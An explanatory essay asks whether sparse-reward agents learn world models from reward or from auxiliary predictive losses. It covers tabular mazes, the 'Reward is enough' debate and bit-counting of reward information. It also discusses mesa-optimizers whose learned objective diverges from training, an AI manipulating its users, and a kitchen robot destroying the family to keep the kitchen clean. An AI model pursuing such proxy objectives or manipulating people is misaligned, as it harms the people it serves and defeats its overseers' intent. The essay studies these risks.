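# Do sparse-reward agents get their world models from reward or from auxiliary predictive losses?

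## Sparse rewards, world models and auxiliary losses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that the environment returns after each action. In many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost all the time. A game might give a reward only at the end of a level, and a robot might receive one only when a part is in its slot. An agent that does well under a sparse reward has usually learned a lot about its surroundings, such as where the walls are and what its actions do. That knowledge could have come from the reward or from the extra training objectives that many agents have, which make the agent predict or reconstruct what it observes. The old and plausible-sounding view that most of it comes from the extra objectives combines several claims, and some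 of its key terms have more than one meaning.

### A maze with one reward

*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives a small example of sparse reward in a maze of 47 squares. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Every move earns 0 except the one that enters the goal, which earns +1 and ends the episode. Every episode starts from the same square.

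What the agent receives at each step is its observation (here the number of its square; in a harder version, a camera picture). Its policy is the rule, usually a probabilistic one, that turns observations into actions. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with a discount factor $\gamma$ (0.95 in this maze) shrinking each one for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

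The value function gives the average return from each square under a given policy. With a single reward of 1, the values under the best policy are 1 for a square next to the goal, 0.95 for the square before it, and $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$ for the start, which is 14 moves away. An agent that knows these values only has to move towards higher values.

Getting the right values is the hard part. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each square and move, 188 entries in all, and after every move it shifts one of them:

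$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the square the agent lands on and $\alpha$ is a step size, 0.1 in the textbook's experiment. The table starts at zero, so the bracket stays at zero until the agent receives a nonzero $r$. The first episode lasted about 1,700 steps, and only the last step changed the table, raising a single entry from 0 to 0.1. After that, nonzero values spread back from the goal by about one square per episode, and the agent needed about 25 episodes to get close to the best route.

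Sutton and Barto also tried an agent with a second table, where it recorded the square and reward that followed each move, even when the reward was zero. Between real moves, the agent replayed 50 remembered transitions and applied the same Q-learning rule to them. It needed 3 episodes instead of 25, with the same reward and an identical first episode. The only additions were this record of how the maze works and the computation to use it, and the part of the record that shows which move leads where does not depend on reward.

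### What a network learns before the first reward

Tables do not scale to camera pictures, so larger agents use neural networks. A typical one has an encoder, which turns the picture into a vector of internal features, the latent state. On top sit two small output layers, or heads: one produces action probabilities, the other a value estimate. The value loss is the squared gap between the estimate $V(s)$ and a target such as $r + \gamma V(s')$. It changes the weights of the value head and, by backpropagation, those of the encoder. The policy loss changes the policy head and the encoder, along an average of terms of the form

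$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(G - V(s)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Moves that led to more return than expected become more likely. So the reward gradient, meaning any weight change computed from a loss that depends on reward, can reach every layer of the network. Nothing in the architecture prevents it from building a map of the maze.

Before the first reward, though, $G$ is zero in every episode. A fresh value head outputs small random numbers, so there is some gradient at first, but it mostly trains the network to output zero everywhere. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves more generally that, for any stochastic policy, the size of the policy gradient approaches zero as rewards get sparser. This result concerns the true gradient, the average over all possible episodes, so collecting bigger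 batches does not make it larger.

Language models have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, using a method that compares several attempts at the same bug. In nearly every group, all attempts scored zero, so there was no variance within the group and no gradient. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. All four stayed at zero, even though two of them got about five times as much training as the others. All four learned a version of the task on which the model began with a success rate of about 20%. The reward gradient is therefore weak at the stage of training when the model almost never succeeds, and it can strengthen later.

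Value losses complicate the picture, because they can pick up something about the environment with no reward at all. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, write the value function as $V = \Phi w$, where each row of $\Phi$ is the latent state for one square and $w$ holds the output weights. Let $R$ be the expected rewards and $P$ the table of probabilities for getting from one square to another under the current policy. If the agent learns from targets of the form $r + \gamma V(s')$ (temporal-difference learning), a value table with no features behind it changes at the rate

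$$\partial_t V = R + \gamma P V - V$$

With $R = 0$, the values decay towards zero unevenly. Each square's value moves towards those of its neighbours, so the differences that last longest follow the layout of the maze. If an agent instead regresses on the full return, its values shrink in proportion and it learns nothing about the layout.

This is less help to a deep network than it sounds. When the features are learned too, they change at the rate

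$$\partial_t \Phi = \alpha\,(R + \gamma P \Phi w - \Phi w)\,w^\top$$

and everything is multiplied by $w$. A network can predict zero everywhere simply by shrinking $w$, and once $w$ is near zero the encoder stops changing.

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) looked for this kind of damage in Atari games by measuring feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which an agent's latent states vary across situations. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, feature rank fell during training in several agents, and almost to zero in one. It held up better in Pong, where points come often. In a version of Pong with most of the reward removed, one unlucky run started to learn only after its features had recovered. An agent with sparse rewards may therefore fail even after it finds a reward, because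 its encoder may by then be too degraded to use it.

In Montezuma's Revenge, adding a loss that had the network predict made-up random rewards kept the rank higher and improved the score. A loss that held some of the network's outputs near their initial values did the same, even though it contains no information about the game's dynamics. A better score after adding an auxiliary loss is therefore poor evidence by itself that the loss has built a world model.

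### Auxiliary losses and the stop-gradient

*Work in Progress* (2020) defines an auxiliary task as one whose only purpose is to drive representation learning by supplying additional gradients. In the camera version of the maze, one such task is to redraw the picture from the latent state, using a second network, the decoder. Another is self-prediction, in which a small network $f$ guesses the agent's next latent state from the current one and the chosen move:

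$$L_{\text{self}} = \lVert f(z_t, a_t) - \mathrm{SG}[z_{t+1}] \rVert^2$$

Both are predictive losses whose targets come from observations, not from reward. Training minimises the reward-based loss plus $\lambda$ times the auxiliary loss, where the designer chooses $\lambda$.

That long first episode gives the reward-based losses one informative target and the self-prediction loss about 1,700. Most of the intuition behind this view comes from that ratio. *Loss is its own Reward* (2016) argues that reward may be delayed and sparse, but self-supervised losses are "instantaneous and ubiquitous". It grants that learning from reward alone is feasible, but objects to the amount of data and computation it takes.

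SG in the formula is the stop-gradient, an operation that lets a value pass forward through the network but blocks learning signals from passing back. Without it, training could reduce the loss by moving the target towards the guess, and the loss would reach zero if the encoder mapped every picture to the same vector. Such an encoder would still have zero loss with the stop-gradient in place, but training would no longer pull the target directly towards the guess. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) analyses the stop-gradient theoretically and shows that many representation-learning methods with different names are based on self-prediction.

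A stop-gradient can also sit between the encoder and the policy and value heads. The policy and value losses then train only the heads, and the encoder learns only from the auxiliary losses. The UNREAL agent in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih et al., 2016) has no such stop-gradient, so both kinds of loss train the encoder, and it is hard to tell afterwards what it learned from each.

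In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained the large networks without reward. They argued that reinforcement learning has difficulty identifying which of millions of weights contributed to a good outcome, so it should have only a few to adjust. For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving and used them to train an image encoder and decoder (about 4.35 million weights) and a network that predicts the next latent state (about 0.42 million). They used reward to train only the controller, which had 867 weights. The agent scored 906 on average, enough to count as solving the game, compared with 632 when the controller received the encoded image without the predictor's internal state.

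This shows that a useful world model can come from prediction alone, but not that reward could not have produced one. The task also doesn't test sparse rewards, since the game gives a reward for each new piece of track, and random driving happened to cover enough of the track to learn from.

### Three things called a world model

Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the meaning of "world model" is still "surprisingly ambiguous", and Oh (2026) makes the same complaint in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*. Three uses of the term need separating here.

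The weakest is predictive features, a latent state that happens to hold what one would need for prediction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make this idea precise in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* In their sense, a network contains a world model if some simple function (a linear one, say) maps its activations to a simplified description of the world, such as a position on a floor plan. The model counts as learned only if the same sort of function does not already work on the raw input. They do not require an ability to simulate actions. The maze agent passes if a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, can read the agent's square from the latent state and a similar probe trained on the pixels cannot.

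Given a state and a move, a transition function returns the next state, and one can feed its output back in to look several moves ahead. The second table in the textbook maze is a transition function, and so is $f$ in the self-prediction loss. Oh calls such a model explicit when it is a separate part that one can query, and implicit when the predictive structure is part of the features or the policy. Designers know where an explicit model is, but someone has to search for an implicit one.

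A planning model is a transition function that some procedure uses to choose or improve actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the world model, which is descriptive, from the planner, which is normative, even if the same training run produces both. Ha and Schmidhuber's driver has a transition function but never plans with it on the track. Its controller chooses actions directly from its inputs, which include the predictor's internal state. Many agents with a self-prediction loss go further and discard $f$ after training, keeping only the features it helped shape.

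### Networks that search

The distinction matters most for a worry from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The training process that adjusts a network's weights is the base optimizer. A trained network that runs such a search itself is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective, which can differ from the objective used in training. In one of the paper's examples, every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. An agent could come out of training with either objective, and only a maze with blue doors would show which one it had learned.

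Their example of a mesa-optimizer is a network that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and picks the plan with the best one. Such a network needs a planning model as well as an objective. If predictive losses supply the model, reward has much less left to build before a search of this kind becomes possible, and the agent's knowledge and its objective then come from different training signals. If reward has to supply both, a sparse reward looks like a poor way to get a mesa-optimizer at all. (Hubinger and colleagues also discuss other conditions, such as varied environments, that may favour one.)

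### One claim or three

The view that sparse-reward agents owe their world models to auxiliary losses comes apart into three claims:

1. Weak gradients: under sparse reward, reward gradients are too weak to build a world model.
2. Predictive construction: predictive losses do build one.
3. No selection: therefore reward does not select for world models.

The weak-gradients and predictive-construction claims can each be true or false in any of the three senses of "world model", and each needs its own test. The test for weak gradients is to train an agent on reward alone and examine its internal representations. The test for predictive construction is to add or remove a predictive loss, keep the reward unchanged, and check what the network can now predict as well as how well it scores. One claim could easily hold without the other. An encoder might be able to learn the same map from either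 source, in which case predictive construction holds and weak gradients fails. The reverse is true if neither source produces the map, which might happen if the predictive loss fills the latent state with irrelevant detail.

The claim that reward does not select for world models does not follow from the other two claims, despite the "therefore", because reward can select for a world model that it did not build. In the textbook maze, reward played no part in recording which move leads where, but the agent with that record found a good route in 3 episodes, while the agent without it took 25. If we ran both for ten episodes and kept the one that earned more reward, we would keep the one with the world model. Something similar can happen within a single network. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the base optimizer selects on outputs, so once rewards arrive, it can strengthen any internal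 mechanism that improves those outputs, including one that a predictive loss produced.

The conclusion also requires that either a world model brings no extra reward, or the reward gradient stays too weak for the agent to learn from that extra reward even after successes become common. The first premise is false in the maze. The second is hard to reconcile with the results of the four methods, which made no progress from zero but all learned from 20%.

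## The argument over whether reward is enough

The best-known case for crediting reward is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a position paper from the AI company DeepMind. It proposes that intelligence, along with abilities such as perception and language, exists to get the agent as much reward as possible. If this claim means that reward trains everything inside the agent, it contradicts the view that sparse-reward agents get their world models from auxiliary losses, but the two are compatible if it means only that reward defines the agent's task. Much of the argument since 2021 comes from people reading the paper in different ways.

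### What the hypothesis claims

Silver and colleagues think an agent can develop perception, language and other abilities through the single goal of maximising reward. They reject the view that each ability needs its own goal, such as labelling objects correctly for perception or predicting the next word for language, because they think an agent in a complicated environment cannot earn much reward without those abilities. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, has to tell good nuts from bad ones and remember where it buried them. In their most extreme example, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it would have to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, and perhaps eventually run a pebble-collecting company.

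A designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving a reward for each correctly named object. Silver and colleagues say their claim is much stronger. They expect abilities to arise from rewards that don't specifically target them, and they think many different rewards should lead to similar abilities.

"Reward is enough" defines knowledge as information internal to the agent. This information may be in the functions that choose actions, predict reward, or predict features of future observations. An explicit transition function therefore counts as knowledge. Some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has learned anything. The rest has to be learned, because there is far more to know than any agent can hold. An early human in the Arctic needed to know about polar bears and ice, while one in Africa needed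 to know about lions and savannah.

"Reward is enough" also argues that reward determines what is worth seeing. How much it matters if an agent mistakes a crocodile for a log depends on whether the agent is swimming or walking, and turning to check for a predator uses energy. An objective that only scores correct labels ignores both facts. This is a good argument that reward should influence what an agent perceives, even if another source provides most of the training signal.

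The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns agents that are already good at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that agents which learn by trial and error will become intelligent in practice, but they don't guarantee how much experience this takes, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. They also write that in very long streams of experience, learning is impossible without intermediate feedback. The amount of experience needed and the lack of intermediate feedback are what make learning difficult for an agent with sparse rewards.

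Their main evidence is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its reward in Go was zero until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This reward is sparse, but every finished game produced a nonzero one, which is much more feedback than the maze agent gets while it is still wandering. AlphaZero also did not have to learn how its environment worked. Its designers gave it the rules of the game and a tree search, as the psychologist and AI researcher Herbert Roitblat points out in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that a sparse reward can teach an agent which positions are good, but it is no evidence that such a reward can teach a transition function.

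### Reward as the problem and reward as the training signal

In a footnote, Silver and colleagues observe that "mountain climbing" can mean the problem of getting up a peak or the ropes and pitons that people use to do it. "Reinforcement learning" is ambiguous in the same way. In their formal setup, an agent is any function $F$ that takes the whole history of observations and actions and returns the next action. Reward is one special number within each observation. With discounting, the problem is to find

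$$\max_F \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\,], \qquad A_t = F(O_1, A_1, \dots, O_t)$$

Since $F$ takes the whole history as input, any learning the agent does is part of $F$. A network that trains on a reward-based loss plus $\lambda$ times a self-prediction loss is one candidate for $F$, and the same network with $\lambda = 0$ is another. The better candidate is the one that earns more reward, whichever loss changed which weights. The textbook agent with the second table also fits this description, because a single +1 defined its problem, regardless of what else it recorded.

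In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues ask whether the reward signal might carry too little information, and reply that an effective agent may use "additional experiential signals". Their examples include a value function, which turns a distant reward into nearer targets, and a model that predicts observations, or features of them, for use in planning. They also say an agent can divide the pursuit of reward into subgoals, including representation learning and model learning. They deny that prediction could be enough by itself, because it gives an agent no principle for choosing actions.

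Sutton was blunter a few months later in an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson asked whether the paper should have covered how to make models. Sutton replied that it couldn't, because it was about the problem, and reward was enough for the problem but "not for the solution". He said the theory is that specifying the reward drives the creation of the model, because an agent needs a model to get the reward.

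An agent with auxiliary losses fits the hypothesis. It could refute only the stronger claim that the reward gradient has to train every part of the agent, which Silver and colleagues do not make. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if any learning signal can count as part of the method, no experiment that adds or removes one can count against it. One could in principle test whether rich environments make these abilities necessary. A pebble collector that did as well as any other while knowing nothing about tides would be weak evidence against the hypothesis. But "Reward is enough" gives no measure of how rich an environment has to be, so a defender could always say that the pebble collector's environment was too simple.

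On where world models come from, the reward-is-enough hypothesis matters mainly to the claim that reward does not select for them, which is false if an agent needs a world model to earn a high reward. The hypothesis leaves open whether sparse rewards provide gradients too weak to train a world model and whether predictive losses build it instead.

### Byrnes on parts that need other signals

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and brain-like AI, took the title more literally. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), he objects that the paper conflates two kinds of reward maximisation. One is evolution, an outer process that selects animals for reproductive success. He thinks it is trivially true that this was enough to produce perception and language, since humans exist. The other is learning within one lifetime from a reward signal, such as the one dopamine carries in the brain. He thinks the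 claim is mostly false for this second kind, because brains also learn by prediction and from other signals.

One of Byrnes's examples is a songbird with an innate way of evaluating its own song. If better singing brings more reward, a bird that sings badly will find practice unrewarding when it most needs to practise. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a slow learner would give up. The solution is to send different reward signals to different parts of the brain. The area that controls the song gets more reward for a better song, and the area that controls how the bird spends its day gets more reward for practising when the song is bad. Byrnes cites neuroscience research for the view that real birds work this way. Both signals are rewards, though, so the example supports using several reward signals rather than predictive losses.

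Byrnes argues against letting reward train perception, using the example of a man called Ned whose whole brain learns by backpropagation. Whenever something terrible happens to Ned, every synapse changes to make it less likely next time. On a camping trip, he hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, which is what the designer wanted. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Byrnes concludes that the parts of the brain that work out what is true should not be trained to maximise reward. That suggests training a world model by prediction and a separate value function by reward.

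How far this applies to artificial agents depends on where the reward comes from. Ned's alarm goes off because he sees a spider, so seeing fewer spiders reduces it. In the maze, the reward comes from the environment, so the agent gets no reward when its encoder mistakes a wall for the goal. Over enough episodes, a reward gradient would correct that mistake. But a single bad episode could still push the encoder in the wrong direction, and an agent with sparse rewards has few informative episodes to average over.

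Byrnes also imagines an AI that is inventing a better solar panel and reporting to its users. He would want a separate training signal for the part that chooses its words, so that the AI's drive to build the panel does not lead it to manipulate the users. He expects the reply that a system with many parts and signals "would still be RL", only more sophisticated. He has no objection if the paper means this, but he did not get that impression from it. The paper's passage on additional signals suggests that it does mean roughly this, so the two sides disagree less about how to build an AI than their titles imply.

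### Vamplew and colleagues on scalar reward

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept reward maximisation but object to the reward being a single number (a scalar), because agents usually have several conflicting goals. They want the reward to be a vector with one entry per goal.

Suppose a robot can work in three ways, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for speed and care. With a weight of $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on care, the totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights favours the balanced option, even if the robot's owner would prefer it. A formula other than a weighted sum could favour it. But if speed and care vary continuously, no single numerical score can represent a preference for care first, with speed used only to break ties.

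None of this is about where world models come from. Vamplew and colleagues agree with the hypothesis on knowledge and learning. They say several rewards might make learning more efficient, but an agent does not strictly need them. They also raise two points that matter when reward is sparse. First, an agent could build internal rewards for events that tend to come before the real one, much as taste rewards an animal for eating long before the nutrients benefit it. Second, an agent that has only ever observed its current reward has no basis for adapting if that reward changes a lot. In the maze, for example, if someone moves the goal, the learned values point to the wrong square, but the record of which move leads where is still correct.

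### Does the hypothesis explain anything?

Roitblat thinks the argument is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and they measure that ability by reward. Saying that maximising reward produces intelligence is then like saying, as Molière's doctor does, that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue. Sutton came close to conceding this in the AIhub interview, where he said that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". He saw this as a merit, because he thought AI research argues too much about how to compute things and too little about what to compute and why. Roitblat is right that this doesn't explain how an agent comes to know anything, but a definition of the problem can't be expected to explain that.

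He also argues that reward can select among behaviours but cannot create them. His example is a mouse thrown into a cave, which does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. This claim is too strong for neural networks, since many small weight changes can add up to behaviour that nobody designed, such as the new opening sequences that AlphaZero found in Go. It better describes the start of training under sparse reward, before the agent's first success. A reader's comment under the article fits the textbook maze even better. It says that animals may learn a lot about their surroundings without any reward, and only use what they learned once doing so brings a reward.

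*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) criticizes the paper's examples and its definition of knowledge. Silver and colleagues say that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness must develop perception, knowledge and language. Glukhov replies that it could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family, which would keep the kitchen permanently clean. This is a serious objection to using such a reward but a weaker one to the hypothesis, because a robot capable of all that would need plenty of perception and knowledge. His criticism of the definition is better. If any internal information counts as knowledge, then an agent full of false beliefs has knowledge, and it may still do well if its surroundings give it few chances to make mistakes.

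Glukhov also doubts that reward can produce inventions. His example is protecting a message from noise by repeating it $N$ times. Each repeat makes errors rarer but lengthens the transmission, so trial and error can find the best $N$. But adjusting $N$ can never lead to block codes, which add a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair it. That is true, but it only shows that a search cannot find what lies outside its options, and a learner with a wider set of options might do better. Finally, he classes agents trained by standard reinforcement learning as reflexive, and says that real intelligence requires a representation of reality in which to try out possible futures. Silver and colleagues would probably agree that such a representation is valuable, since they include agents that plan with a learned model. Experiments are needed to test whether reward alone can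 produce one, and Glukhov offers none.

### Where Silver and Sutton stand now

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) are more cautious about the old hypothesis. They say there is "an argument" that one reward signal may be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence. They now suggest that a neural network could combine many measurements into a reward and that users' feedback could adjust it. This partly addresses Glukhov's worry about the kitchen and Vamplew and colleagues' worry about changing goals, although the network still outputs one number. Silver and Sutton also admit that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

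Their essay also describes a use for learned world models. A health assistant might predict the reward from a recommendation and its effects on a user's heart rate and sleep, then plan with those predictions. When a prediction is wrong, the agent corrects the model. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, Fortune (2026) reported. The Decoder connects the company to the essay and describes world models as the centre of its vision. This slightly overstates their role, since the essay introduces them as "one possible way" to ground an agent's thinking in the world.

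In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton described an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component and a transition model. Patel had been asking whether reward carries enough information for everything an agent must learn. Sutton answered that agents learn from all their data, and said of the transition model, "It's not learned from reward." In his account, the agent builds the model by acting and seeing what happens, and reward is a small but crucial part of what the model has to predict.

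One of the four researchers who wrote *Reward is enough* therefore accepts something close to the predictive-construction claim, at least for explicit transition models. But he was describing how he thinks an agent should work, and we can't tell from an agent built that way what the reward gradient would have produced without the model.

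## How much information a reward carries

Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether reward carries enough information for everything an agent must learn. Counting bits partly answers this question. A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Counting bits supports the claim that sparse rewards provide weak gradients, but less strongly than people often think.

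### The entropy of success or failure

Suppose the maze agent now has 100 steps per episode. It gets +1 if it reaches the goal in time and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p$ be its current chance of success. In information theory, an outcome with probability $q$ carries $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so surprising outcomes carry more. Weighting success and failure by how often they happen gives the entropy of the reward, the average information per episode:

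$$H(p) = p\,\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.01$, a success carries 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred episodes. Each failure carries about 0.014 bits, because it was almost certain. The average is 0.08 bits per episode.

A full map of the maze has 188 entries, one for each move from each square. If the agent knows nothing about how the squares connect, each entry could be any of 47 squares, and the map takes up to $188 \times \log_2 47 \approx 1{,}040$ bits. The last column below gives the fewest episodes in which success-or-failure rewards could supply that many bits, if the success rate stayed the same and every bit went into the map.

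| Chance of success | Bits per episode | Episodes for 1,040 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,040 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 13,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 92,000 |

An agent that already knows moves lead to neighbouring squares has much less to learn. It needs at most 188 bits, one per move, to record whether a wall blocks it.

Entropy is also only a ceiling, because some of it may be luck. A slot machine that pays out on half of all pulls, whatever the player does, gives a reward with 1 bit of entropy and no information about how to play. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, subtract the luck. With $R$ for the return and $\Theta$ for the policy's weights, the information that the return carries about the policy is

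$$I(R;\Theta) = H(R) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,[H(R \mid \Theta = \theta)]$$

They estimated this by running many random, untrained policies. A variant based on whether an episode was close to optimal tracked how well learning algorithms did on benchmark tasks more closely than the alternatives they tried.

A return can also carry more than 1 bit. The original maze has no time limit, so the agent always reaches the goal eventually, and the discounted return depends on how long that took. In principle, the return can therefore carry several bits. But for the first square of that 1,700-step first episode, the return is about $10^{-38}$, which is far too small to affect a network's training.

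### What the observations carry

Observations appear to carry far more information than rewards. In *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), one agent plays a version of the video game Bossfight in which it only has to dodge projectiles for 100 steps. It receives each frame as 6,720 numbers (35 by 64 pixels in three colours). At 8 bits per number, an episode contains about 5.4 million bits of pixels, compared with at most 1 bit for whether the agent survived. A loss for predicting the next frame would use all 6,720 of that frame's numbers as targets.

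The ratio of 5.4 million to one greatly overstates prediction's advantage over reward. Most pixels in a game don't change from one moment to the next, so they carry almost no new information. Much of what does change can't be predicted, however long a network trains.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the learnable structure in a dataset, which they call its epiplexity. They look for the model that gives the shortest total description of the dataset within a fixed amount of computation. The information in that model is the epiplexity, and whatever the model still can't predict counts as random. In CIFAR-5M, a collection of small pictures, over 99% of the information was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Text had the most structure of the datasets they compared, but that structure was still a tiny fraction of the text's total information.

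Cutting the Bossfight figure by 99% would still leave 54,000 bits, far more than 1. This is only a rough illustration, since the percentage comes from still pictures. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity does not mean the structure is useful for a given task. For example, a network could learn a lot about how the background scrolls and nothing about projectiles.

The count shrinks in the maze as well, even though its observations contain no noise. The maze never changes, and the agent learns nothing new by repeating a move from the same square, so the observations can't provide more than the 1,040 bits in the map. Treating all 1,700 squares of the first episode as new information would give about 9,400 bits, since naming one of 47 squares takes 5.6 bits. The limit of 1,040 bits is still hundreds of times what the reward provides.

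### Bits per token

People now make the same comparison for language models, which process text in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning, it writes a whole answer and typically gets one reward at the end.

In *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, John Schulman argued that supervised training provides more bits as an episode gets longer, while policy-gradient training provides $O(1)$ bits per episode, regardless of length. With thousands of tokens per episode, policy-gradient training therefore provides about 1,000 times less information per token. One of the company's training runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so at 1 bit per attempt it provided about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero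 had 5.3 million episodes, which comes to less than a megabyte at the same rate. If Schulman is right, reinforcement learning should need to change very few weights, and the company's fine-tuning results were consistent with this.

Even 320,000 bits may be an overestimate. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post about the debate that followed, considers $K$ attempts at a problem with one right answer. The rewards show only which of the attempted answers was right, if any, so together they carry at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits about the right answer. That limit is about 5 bits for 32 attempts at one problem, or about 50,000 bits for 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems.

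The philosopher Toby Ord gives similar figures in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so that is the most a model can learn from a token at the start of pretraining. Later in pretraining, the model can use the preceding text to predict the next token, and the figure falls to about 3 bits. Ord estimates that reasoning models in training wrote more than 10,000 tokens before each reward, which gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For the longest tasks that models could then do, he guesses that each episode took a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million.

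Ord checks the 3 bits against GPT-4's storage capacity, which he estimates at about 3 bits per token of training data. This shows that the model had room for that much information, but not that it learned that much about the world. Some of the 3 bits encode the exact wording of sentences that could have been worded differently, which Finzi and colleagues would count as random.

These comparisons favor reward in one respect, because they credit it with up to one bit per episode. Ord notes that reward carries a full bit only when the success rate is 50%. Suppose a question has a one-token answer and a model guesses at random among 100,000 tokens. Learning the right answer gives the model 16.6 bits, while learning only whether its guess was right gives it 0.00018 bits on average. The right answer always carries at least as much information as the reward, because the model can use it to check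 its guess.

The usual scaling laws for language models roughly imply that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much training as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If so, most of the training happens at success rates so low that the reward carries almost no information, although this region looks like a thin strip at the left edge of a graph of $H(p)$ with a linear axis. Pretraining takes a language model past this region before its first reward, but an agent that learns from scratch under a sparse reward has to start there.

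### Why a long gradient does not help

A network with a billion weights has a gradient with a billion entries, so it may seem odd that an episode should provide only 1 bit. *sft v rl* answers with the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on some data can add information about a thing the data came from. Let $S$ be the unknown right answer, $\tau$ the model's attempt, $r$ a reward of 0 or 1, and $g$ the weight update, which the training algorithm computes from $\tau$ and $r$. Then

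$$I(g;S) \le I\big((\tau,r);S\big) = I(r;S \mid \tau) \le H(r \mid \tau) \le 1$$

where $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. The equality in the middle holds because the model wrote its attempt without access to the answer, so the attempt by itself carries no information about it. The training algorithm could compute the long vector $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$ before seeing the reward. The reward only determines what number to multiply it by.

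That equality fails for an agent exploring a maze if $S$ is the maze's layout, because $\tau$ includes the squares the agent visited, which depend on the walls. After a success, the policy gradient sums $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ over every step of the route, so the update carries information about where the agent went. One rewarded episode could in principle put many bits about the maze into the weights. The language-model bound therefore doesn't apply unchanged to agents that receive observations as they act.

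This loophole matters much less in practice under a sparse reward. If an episode has zero return and there is no value estimate to compare it with, it produces no update, so the agent learns nothing from what it saw. After a success, the update makes the moves the agent took more likely, but it does not directly train the network to predict the next square.

### What bootstrapping changes

Temporal-difference learning is a bigger exception, because it bootstraps: its target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, contains another of the agent's own estimates.

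Suppose the agent is on a square with value 0.855 and tries to move to one with value 0.9, but does not know whether there is a wall between them. The reward is 0 either way. If the move works, the target is $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$. If a wall stops the agent, the target is $0.95 \times 0.855 \approx 0.812$. The target therefore reveals whether there is a wall, so a single unrewarded step can carry up to 1 bit about the maze. If $V$ were the same on both squares, the targets would be equal and would carry no information about the wall.

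Once values differ between squares, a reward-based loss can provide information about transitions at every step, and $H(p)$ no longer limits how much it provides per episode. All of this information comes from observing $s'$, but reward determines which squares differ in value, and so which differences show up in the target. Two squares equally far from the goal have the same value under the best policy, so this loss gives the agent something closer to a table of distances to the goal than to a map.

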